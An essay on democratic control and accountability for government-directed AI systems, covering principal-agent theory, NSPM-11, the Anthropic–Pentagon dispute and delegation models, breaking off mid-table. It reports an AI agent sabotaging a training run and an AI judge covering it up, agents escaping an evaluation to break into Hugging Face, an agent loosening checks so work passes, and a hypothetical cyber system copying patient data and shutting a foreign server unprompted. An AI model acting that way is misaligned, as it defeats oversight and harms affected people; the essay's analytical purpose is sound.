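# Democratic control and accountability for government-directed general-purpose AI systems

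## What these systems are and what accountability requires

Democratic control of government AI means that elected leaders direct the AI systems the state uses, and that legislatures, courts and auditors find out what those systems did and hold people responsible for it. It borrows from older methods of controlling armies and civil servants. Defence ministries now need it daily because AI systems are used for military and intelligence tasks and often act in situations that no order covered.

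A general-purpose AI system is an AI model, together with the tools it can use, that can do many kinds of task. The model is usually a large language model, which takes instructions in ordinary language. Its tools are the software it can operate, such as a search engine, a code editor or the controls of a network. The system is government-directed when its instructions come from a state body. Its political controllers are the elected leaders, and the ministers or secretaries answerable to them, who have lawful authority over it.

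### How such a system differs from a weapon or a database

A general-purpose AI system receives a command as a sentence and has to work out what the sentence requires. By contrast, a database returns the records that match a query, and a drone that follows waypoints flies a route that somebody fixed in advance.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists what military AI agents (models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps) can do: interpret goals, build a picture of the situation, plan, call tools, work for long periods and coordinate with other agents. Each ability creates a way of losing control that older automation lacked or had only in part. An enemy can plant false data that changes how an agent interprets a genuine order. A series of small, authorised tool calls can together have an irreversible result. An agent may also acknowledge a correction and carry on much as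 before. In Sahoo's hypothetical surveillance mission, a commander tells the drones to disregard a false target, and one drone shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes the change as a transfer of initiative and interpretation from people to the system. It concludes that agents based on language models are unlikely to be justifiable in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. The same transfer happens outside lethal operations with any broadly worded order, such as one to defend a computer network.

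The system gains discretion, which is the range of actions an agent may choose among without a further order. A database has no discretion and a conventional weapon has little, but people have to decide how much to allow an AI system.

### Buying, adapting and building

A state can come to direct such a system in three ways.

- **Buying.** The state pays for access to a model that a company has trained and continues to update. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that the state stays legally accountable for military action while it relies on commercial suppliers for models, computing power and interfaces. The supplier's technical limits can then become the real limits on an operation.
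- **Adapting.** The state uses a version of a commercial model made for official work. Fortune (2026) reported that American service members had gained access to military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, alongside a specialised version of Google's Gemini.
- **Building.** The state develops the model itself. Before it turned to commercial products, the US military relied on what one official called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere.

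Whether a ministry builds its own model or buys access to one matters when something goes wrong and somebody has to explain it. A ministry that built its model should hold the training records, but one that bought access may have to ask the company for them, and its right to get them depends on the contract.

### The scale of use at the Pentagon

The clearest figures come from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In 2025 it announced contracts with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, at first mainly for office work.

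Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly from a base of about 80,000 people. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million users in June 2026. In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quoted a figure of 1.7 million users out of 3 million personnel from James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who said about half a million of those users were on the tools nearly every day. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official. The two totals cannot both count individual people on the same date. Mazol's matches one the Pentagon had published at the end of August, so it may have been out of date. The number of near-daily users is a better measure of dependence on the platform than either total.

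The May 2026 agreements bear more directly on democratic control. Eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks for what the War Department's release called "lawful operational use". Some accounts list seven because Oracle joined later on the day of the announcement (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic, a supplier then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models, was not among the eight. Mazol said in September that the most advanced models would go onto secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, which restrict access further.

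The US military also uses AI to plan combat. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that the military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages.

### What accountability means

Political scientists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and may have knowledge or aims that the principal does not share. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each agent is accountable to its principal.

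The definition most useful here comes from Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. It has four parts:

- an **actor**, who may be a person or an organisation;
- a **forum**, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior;
- an **account**, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify conduct, and which the forum can question and judge;
- **consequences**, which the actor may face as a result.

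Some consequence must be possible, or the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal. A minister may have to resign, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can still expose a failure that parliament then pursues.

Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and control, which people often confuse with it. Transparency is not enough for accountability, because published information may never reach a forum that can judge it. Control is broader than accountability, because orders, budgets and laws all direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain it. A cyber command could therefore have complete control of an AI system, including a working off switch, and still answer to nobody for how it used the system.

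An AI system can generate an explanation of what it did, but it cannot be the actor in this definition because it has nothing at stake in the forum's judgement. The actor has to be a person or an organisation, such as the commander who gave the order, the official who approved the system, the minister, or perhaps the supplier. Bovens calls the difficulty of choosing among them the problem of many hands. A forum can call to account the whole organisation, the official at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. Bovens considers this last approach, individual accountability, the fairest for imposing sanctions. It is also demanding, because the forum has to establish what each person contributed, and with an AI system those people include engineers and contractors.

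### How civilians control officers

Armed forces have long posed a version of this problem, since officers know more about war than the politicians who command them. *Armed Servants* (Feaver 2003) treats civilians as principals and the military as their agent. Officers "work" when they diligently do what civilians want, and "shirk" when they pursue other goals, however energetically. Shirking includes inflating estimates of a threat. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens 2003) adds foot-dragging and leaking to the press.

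On this account obedience depends on what officers expect. A simplified inequality, cruder than Feaver's own model, shows the logic. An officer works when

*d × p × c > g*

where *d* is the chance that civilians detect shirking, *p* the chance that they punish it once detected, *c* the cost of the punishment to the officer, and *g* what the officer would gain by shirking. The gain grows with the preference gap, the distance between what the agent would choose and what the principal would choose with the same information.

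Feaver's attention to *p* sets the theory apart, because earlier principal-agent models assumed punishment. President Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur, a popular war hero, led a generation of officers to expect punishment. According to Owens's summary of the book, civilians watched closely in the 1990s, but officers doubted that President Clinton would punish them, and shirking spread. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) later examined MacArthur's case alongside General Colin Powell's resistance to Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

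Competence does not excuse shirking. *Agency Theory*, a paper on the model's use in Africa, quotes Feaver: "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong." The same rule applies to an AI system whose analysis is better than the minister's.

### Which parts of that account fail for an AI system

The means of control below are Feaver's. Some carry over to software and some do not.

| Means of control | With officers | With an AI system |
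|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the task | Civilians set strategy and rules of engagement | Works, and software can enforce the limits |
| Rewarding with autonomy | Officers value being left alone | No effect on a system without lasting interests |
| Selection | Civilians choose among different people | Testing takes its place, but all copies share the result |
| Outside watchers | The press and rival services raise alarms | Weak where outsiders cannot see the network |
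| Audits and inspections | Regular checks and public hearings | Work on stored records, after the event |
| Withdrawing authority | Civilians take the task back | Quick, if staff can still do the work |
| Punishment | Budget cuts, forced retirement, military justice | Reaches only the people around the system |

Punishment is the largest loss. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect and that prison cannot deter it. Retraining it or switching it off changes the system afterward but puts no pressure on it when it acts. In the inequality, *c* is zero, so better detection deters nothing, although it still helps people find what to repair.

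Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examine the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory one by one and find that the preference gap can remain even without self-interest, because biased training data, errors in the model or a badly defined objective can make an AI system diverge from its principal's goals. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen a tolerance or drop a diagnostic check, and the run would finish, but the scientists would lose the evidence that something was wrong.

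The state could punish the organisation instead of the AI system. DeBardeleben accepts that companies and agencies should be liable, and that liability makes them more careful. But liability affects the system only through the limits and checks that they install beforehand. Giving an AI system something to lose looks worse, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

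When a minister dismisses an officer, a different person takes over, but replacing one running copy of a model with another leaves the fault in place, and the same fault may be present wherever the state uses that model. A second AI system may not be a reliable check if it resembles the first. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

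AI systems also act faster than people can review what they do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days.

An AI system has one clear advantage over an officer when it comes to reconstructing decisions. Nobody could recall 17,600 decisions accurately, but a log (the stored record of a system's inputs, outputs, tool use and approvals) can preserve each of them if someone has set it up to do so. A log still covers only part of what Bovens requires, because a person has to supply the justification. A paper from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that tracing an output back to its source data does not explain why the action was right.

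Wuttke and colleagues warn that once AI has replaced human expertise, a government may find it hard to withdraw the AI's authority and take the task back.

### The port case

The following case is invented but plausible, since Foreign Policy predicts that militaries will adopt AI agents within the next few years for work that includes offensive cyber operations.

A defence cyber command tells an AI system to "keep the port's networks running". At 02:10 the system finds an intrusion, which the attacker has routed through a domestic clinic and a server in an allied country. Within four minutes, with no further order, the system:

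- blocks the intruder on the port's own network;
- copies the clinic's traffic, including patient data;
- shuts down the foreign server, which also stops an ambulance dispatch service.

All three acts plausibly serve the instruction, which set a goal without specifying how to reach it, so "shirking" describes none of them well. But they differ in kind. Blocking the intruder is ordinary defence of a network the system was told to protect. The copying collects private data on people in the government's own country, and the shutdown is an operation on an ally's territory. An officer on the night shift might have telephoned a superior before doing either, even if only to protect their own career.

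Anyone who has to direct such a system, or judge its use, would need answers to these questions:

- Who had the authority to give the instruction, and could the supplier have limited what the system did with it?
- Which of the three acts should have waited for a person, when waiting might have cost the port its network?
- What standing instructions, the written rules a system follows when no specific order applies, would have covered a clinic and a foreign server that nobody had thought of?
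- If a commander had wanted the patient data for another purpose, what would have prevented an order to take it?
- Who approved the system for this work, on what tests, and who can withdraw it the next morning?
- Does the log connect each act to the instruction and the data behind it, and can anyone outside the command read it?
- How would a legislature, a court or an inspector general learn of the operation if it is secret?
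- Who answers in law to the clinic's patients, to the allied government, and to a caller whose ambulance did not come?

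## Deciding who may direct the system and who may limit its use

In the port case, the cyber command needed authority to give its instruction, and any limit on the system needed a source of authority too. A state can set out both the power to direct a system and the limits on its use in a statute, an executive directive, a contract with the supplier, or the charter of a board whose members decide together. The table draws on American practice.

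| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote against a veto | Months or years | Courts, if somebody has the right to sue; Congress, through funding |
| Executive directive | The president or secretary who issued it, or a successor | A day | Superiors in the chain of command |
| Contract | Both parties, though the government can usually terminate alone | Days to months | The two parties, but rarely anyone the system harms |
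| Board with several members | Congress, if a statute created it; otherwise the official who did | Years for a statutory board, a day for one set up by order | The board itself, if the law makes its consent necessary |

A directive suits rules that need frequent revision, but the people it restrains, or their immediate superiors, can rewrite it. Britain's main rulebook for defence AI, JSP 936, has the same weakness because it is a ministry publication and not an Act of Parliament. A contract can control when a company may update a model, which an order to soldiers cannot do. A board makes it harder for one person to act alone, but a president can ignore a board that only gives advice.

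The United States has so far relied mostly on directives and contracts.

### What NSPM-11 orders

President Trump signed the main American directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security systems. Its policy has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
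- Adaptation: agencies should adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where a commercial product will not do.
- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.

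The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective". Every link is an individual, so an AI system cannot be a link, even if it assigns tasks to other AI systems. In the port case, the authority to shut down the foreign server would have to trace back to an officer with the power to order the shutdown.

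The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure that no company has the capability to prevent the use of a system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's promise never to use a remote off switch would not satisfy this rule, because the supplier would still have the capability. The text leaves unclear whether the rule covers refusals that a supplier trained into the model before delivery, or a contract that forbids a use without any technical means of preventing it.

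As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements.

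Commanders, directors and agency heads at every level of command "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting the civil-liberties obligations. In Bovens's terms, this identifies the actors who must account for their conduct, but no forum to which they must account other than their own superiors.

Under its final clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Presidents routinely include this wording, and Biden's earlier memorandum had it. The clinic's patients would have to rely on a statute or the Constitution to sue over the copying of their data.

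NSPM-11 left much of the detail for later. It gave the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a governance policy with reporting requirements. A classified annex was due by the same date. An official applying NSPM-11 should confirm whether the policy and annex are in force, because the memorandum has no procedure for approving a high-risk use.

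### What the earlier memorandum prohibited

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. A framework published with NSM-25 listed prohibited uses, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. Among other things, it barred agencies from using AI to:

- profile or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights;
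- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration classification;
- take people out of the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Some of these bans repeated existing law, as the word "unlawfully" shows. Others went further. Under the framework, an analyst did not need a legal opinion to know that inferring ethnicity from faces was forbidden. NSPM-11 rescinded the old memorandum and its associated guidance in one sentence, and the analyst now has to ask whether the particular use is lawful.

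### The case for NSPM-11 and the criticism

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that soldiers and intelligence officers need the best systems quickly and that the memorandum keeps lines of accountability clear. Some groups that favour AI regulation also welcomed parts of the memorandum. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the updated policies and the plans to recruit technical staff.

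Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, makes a fuller case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The government depends on models it did not design and cannot replicate, so its leverage comes from what it can offer suppliers, what it can threaten to end, and how many rivals it can buy from. Nguyen also approves of bringing testing into the national security agencies. Under Biden, frontier model testing went through a civilian standards body, and companies took part voluntarily.

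In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objects that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect the rights it mentions. EPIC also criticises the references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The port's clinic would almost certainly treat some noncitizens.

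In Nguyen's view, the memorandum's main gap is that it forbids unlawful surveillance but does not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to decide what is unlawful. The Pentagon and Anthropic had already spent months fighting over that question.

### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It also set two limits that Anthropic would not give up, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic had no technical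 means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

The argument began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained those two in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

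On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

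The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, accusing it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Agencies began removing Claude that day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Formal designations under two procurement laws reached Anthropic the same day.

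Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress had assigned review under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The courts then reached different results:

- On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction. According to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk*, it stopped the government from enforcing the designation before Lin and halted Trump's ban on federal use.
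- On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI supply during a war.
- On 27 August Lin ruled that the ban and the designation before the California court were illegal. The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process.
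- On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

The August and September rulings can stand together because the statutes define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious insertion of functions or other subversion | On the majority's reading, also manipulation with good intentions |
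| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The judges also assessed Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin considered a model already running on Pentagon systems and found that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. On those findings, the deployed model already met the condition that NSPM-11 would set in June. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the next version. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

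Both points are correct, and they call for different safeguards. Secure hosting protects a running model from interference, but only testing and the freedom to reject an update can address changes in the next model.

In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government has said it will appeal the August ruling (The Next Web, *US judge strikes down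 Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The Pentagon's position rests on the democratic argument that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can remove the head of an AI company, who also lacks the classified information needed to judge an operation. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view, stating that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

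This argument is persuasive where a supplier could intervene in an operation. Michael gave one piece of evidence that Anthropic could, saying that in December 2025 it had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander could not accept having to make that call in an emergency. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the one operation an Anthropic executive had asked about.

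The argument is weaker against a supplier that states its limits before the sale, because the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor, but the court found it illegal to punish Anthropic.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the designation, Thayer agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Buying from several suppliers would reduce that uncertainty without declaring any of them a danger. Michael promised in May that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded" on one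 model, as Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports. Having several suppliers would not help if every leading company refused the same use, and a few executives would then be making defence policy.

The kind of limit a supplier sets also matters. Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability, and a model's developer has evidence about reliability that a ministry may lack. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly that the law had fallen behind the technology. That is a political judgement, and Anthropic has no more standing to make it for the country than any other company.

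Even so, the September ruling leaves suppliers in a difficult position. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains of the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If a company cannot decline a use without risking its other government business, its consent to "all lawful uses" is weak evidence that those uses are safe.

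Supplier limits would not have helped in the port case. Anthropic's policy allowed offensive cyber operations, and copying one clinic's traffic is probably not mass surveillance. Amodei said in June that if the military had used Claude in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that would not have crossed the company's red lines either.

### How much "lawful" rules out

The objection to "all lawful purposes" is that the executive is usually the first to decide what is lawful, and often does so in secret. An agency's lawyers advise on a proposed use, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can settle disagreements inside the government. People outside the government may never learn of the decision. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was certain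 to intercept their communications.

Secret court proceedings in which nobody argues the other side can leave a mistaken reading of the law in place for years. From 2006, the National Security Agency collected Americans' telephone records in bulk under a provision of the Patriot Act that let it obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The government read "relevant" to cover records of nearly all calls, and a secret court repeatedly approved the programme. Edward Snowden disclosed it in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the provision had never authorised it. An AI contract limited to lawful uses would have allowed the agency to analyse those records for nine years.

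Gaps in the law are also a problem. No American statute bans lethal autonomous weapons in general. The main restraint is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that the secretary can revise and was ordered to update in NSPM-11. Agencies can also buy some location and browsing data that they would need a warrant to demand. Using AI to combine such data about millions of people could amount to mass surveillance in the ordinary sense, even if each purchase was lawful.

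Still, "lawful" excludes a good deal. Soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders, and the Constitution binds the government whatever the contract allows. "Mass surveillance" is also vague. If Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about its meaning, they would argue in private or before a contract tribunal, and the people under surveillance would have no part in either.

The two arguments are compatible. Neither a supplier nor the office that wants to use state power is well placed to set the limits of that power. Nguyen proposes that Congress write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, along with the revised weapons rules and the assurance requirements. That would help most if Congress defined the forbidden conduct, because a statute that only repeated the word "unlawful" would let the executive's lawyers decide what it means.

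### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 act also declares a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Lawmakers can use these provisions to ask questions, but none of them prohibits a weapon.

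In 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data about Americans that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The Senate did not pass it.

The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 is the next opportunity. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports the House committee's approval on 4 June, the day before Trump signed NSPM-11. A Senate committee added rules on AI and autonomous weapons to the Senate's version, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Committee approval does not make these provisions law, and the two chambers can still drop them when they negotiate the final text.

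The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in December. It combines the defence provisions with the annual intelligence bill, so it could set one limit for both soldiers and intelligence officers. Anyone relying on it should check in the enacted text whether each AI provision forbids a use or only requires a report, whether the secretary can waive it, and whether Congress learns of a waiver.

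### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act contains binding prohibitions, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government body or a company operates them. EU governments wanted the exemption because the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state.

The exemption depends on a system's purpose, so it can lapse. If a Dutch cyber command used an exempt system to defend military networks and then lent it to the police for criminal investigations, the Act would apply to the police use. A company that sells a general-purpose model on the European market still has duties under the Act for that model, even if a defence ministry is among its customers.

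Limits on exclusively military or intelligence uses have to come from national law and constitutions and from the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither ministries nor critics can therefore use the AI Act, including its list of banned practices, to show whether a military system is acceptable.

### If the state builds the system itself

All of these arrangements assume that a company develops the model. If a government ran the development itself, no supplier could refuse, and the same leaders would control both how the system is trained and how it is used. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a single American project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The report takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. Drawing on interviews with experts, it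 proposes seven features:

- Technical staff report dangerous capabilities to the leadership at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a listed capability appears.
- Staff or leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and the project has to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.
- A board of technical experts approves or rejects major decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions.
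- Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division follows rival states and plans for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- Researchers develop ways to verify international limits on AI.
- The board sets limits on how far AI systems may automate the project's own research.

The board matters most to the question of authority because Congress would give it legal power to reject decisions, and a project leader could not simply overrule or dissolve it. The reporting rules matter too, since the board can reject only what it hears about. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to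 less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously.

The design is better suited to preventing accidents than abuse. Technical experts can judge whether a model is likely to escape control. But their expertise gives them no special authority to decide whether the state should use the model to watch its own citizens, so elected representatives need a place in that decision.

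The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provides a precedent. Congress took the nuclear programme away from the Army and gave it to a five-member civilian commission. The president appointed the members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission owned the fissionable material and the plants that produced it, but it could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. A military committee advised the commission and could take disagreements to the president through the service secretaries. The commission had to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed".

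The president decided how many atomic weapons to make and could order their delivery to the armed forces, the commission controlled production, and Congress had a permanent right to information. In 1948 the military asked for custody of the weapons, but President Truman refused and left them with the commission.

A legislature could divide authority over a state AI project along similar lines, with one body holding the trained model and another deciding on its missions. This division would be harder to enforce for software than for bombs, which had to be taken out of a guarded building. An insider could copy a model, and a command with lawful access could repurpose it by typing a different instruction. The body with custody would therefore need to control copying and the permissions of each running system. Those permissions would have to be set before an emergency, because five commissioners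 could not have met in the four minutes the port system took to act.

The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 after years of criticism that the two jobs conflicted. An AI project that judged the safety of its own models would have the same conflict, which is a reason to put the auditors under a different head. Anyone designing a new board would also need to check whether current law still permits the 1946 rule against dismissal. The Trump administration has challenged similar protections at other agencies, and if the president can dismiss board members at will, he may do so the first time they refuse.

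## Deciding how much to leave to the system

After a state settles who directs an AI system, it must still decide how much the system may do without approval. Political controllers delegate because they lack the time and information to decide everything. A minister cannot monitor network traffic around the clock, for example, and a cyberattack may be over before an official has explained it to the minister.

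Whoever has the information needed for a decision may have different aims from whoever delegates it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) observes that legislatures have long faced this problem with expert agencies. A legislature that intervenes too often loses the benefit of the agency's expertise, but an agency left entirely alone may pursue its own aims.

Economists have a simple model of this trade-off. Bengt Holmström set out the general problem in the 1970s and 1980s, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved the version below in 1991. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran applied the same reasoning to Congress in *Delegating Powers* (1999). They studied major postwar laws and found that Congress gave agencies less discretion when the other party held the presidency, when it would expect a larger preference gap.

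### A model of delegation

Suppose the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In network defence, 0 might mean only watching an intruder and 1 might mean cutting every connection. Only the agent knows θ, but it prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is the preference gap, so an agent with a positive *b* always goes too far. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

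The principal cannot pay or punish the agent and can only restrict its choices. That assumption suits an AI system, which punishment does not reach. The principal has three options:

- **A fixed order.** Without knowing θ, the best order is 1/2. The average of (1/2 − θ)² over all values of θ is 1/12, or 0.083.
- **Full discretion.** The agent always chooses θ + *b*, so the loss is always *b*².
- **Discretion up to a cap.** The agent may choose any action up to a limit *c*. It takes the action it prefers while θ + *b* is below *c*, and it chooses *c* for every higher θ.

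The cap constrains the agent when θ lies between *c* − *b* and 1, and the average θ there is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. The best cap equals that average, because it is the principal's best guess of θ in that range. Solving *c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2 gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

The loss then has two parts. When θ is below 1 − 2*b*, the agent chooses freely and the loss is *b*², which contributes (1 − 2*b*)*b*². Above that point, the action stays at 1 − *b* while θ goes from *b* below the action to *b* above it, which contributes (2/3)*b*³. The total is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ for any *b* up to 1/2.

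| Preference gap *b* | Fixed order | Full discretion | Discretion capped at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
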